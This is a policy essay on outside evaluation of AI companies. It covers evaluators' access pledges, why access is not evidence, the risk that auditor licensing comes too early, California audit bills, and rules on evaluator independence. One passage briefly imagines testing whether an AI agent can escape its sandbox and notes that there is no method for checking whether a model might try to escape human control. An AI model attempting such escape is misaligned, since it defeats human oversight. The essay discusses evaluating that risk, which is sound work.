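Companies have so far offered evaluators access more readily than independence. After Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and cited the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible choices but says the arrangement gives them less access than employees have.

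Even full access wouldn't be enough, for the reason given in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Suppose one evaluator spends a month inside a company, reads whatever she likes and reports that she saw nothing alarming. Another sees much less but runs 200 representative attempts to make an agent leave its sandbox, and none succeeds. The second evaluator can say that the true success rate is probably below about 1.5%, and others can check her work. Readers have to take the first evaluator's impression on trust, even if it is well informed.

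Good evidence also requires a claim to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check. There are no settled methods for testing whether a model might try to escape human control.

### Whether licensing could come too early

If the methods are this unsettled, a licence might do harm, because large firms can spread its cost over more audits. Suppose fees, paperwork and staff time come to $200,000 a year. That adds $200 to each audit for a global firm that does 1,000 AI audits a year, and $50,000 for a non-profit that does four. The global firm could end up with the market even if it knows far less about testing agents.

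Licensing can also lock in weak methods. An auditor who has to follow the approved procedure has little reason to try a better one, and the client can cite a pass even if the procedure is weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

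Business groups made a similar case in California. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. She said a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber also argued that the seven-member commission then planned under SB 813 couldn't have the expertise to write standards for everything from hospitals to power grids. The Chamber's members include companies that might have to pay for audits, so they have a reason to prefer delay.

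Supporters reply that waiting also has drawbacks. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several California bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and by what standards. If legislators won't require audits without such rules, waiting for audits to become common before writing the rules will produce neither. Audits under the Accord are also about to start without any vetting, so delaying a licence until the science improves would leave unvetted auditors doing this work in the meantime.

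The objections are strongest against licences that certify competence in testing, because the testing methods may not last a year. They are much weaker against rules on independence, because an evaluator can disclose who pays it, refuse payments tied to its findings, keep its records and state the limits of its access whatever benchmark it uses. A registry could require all of this now at little cost to a small non-profit. Licences for particular tests could be added one at a time, once each test reliably gives the same result when two laboratories run it on the same model.
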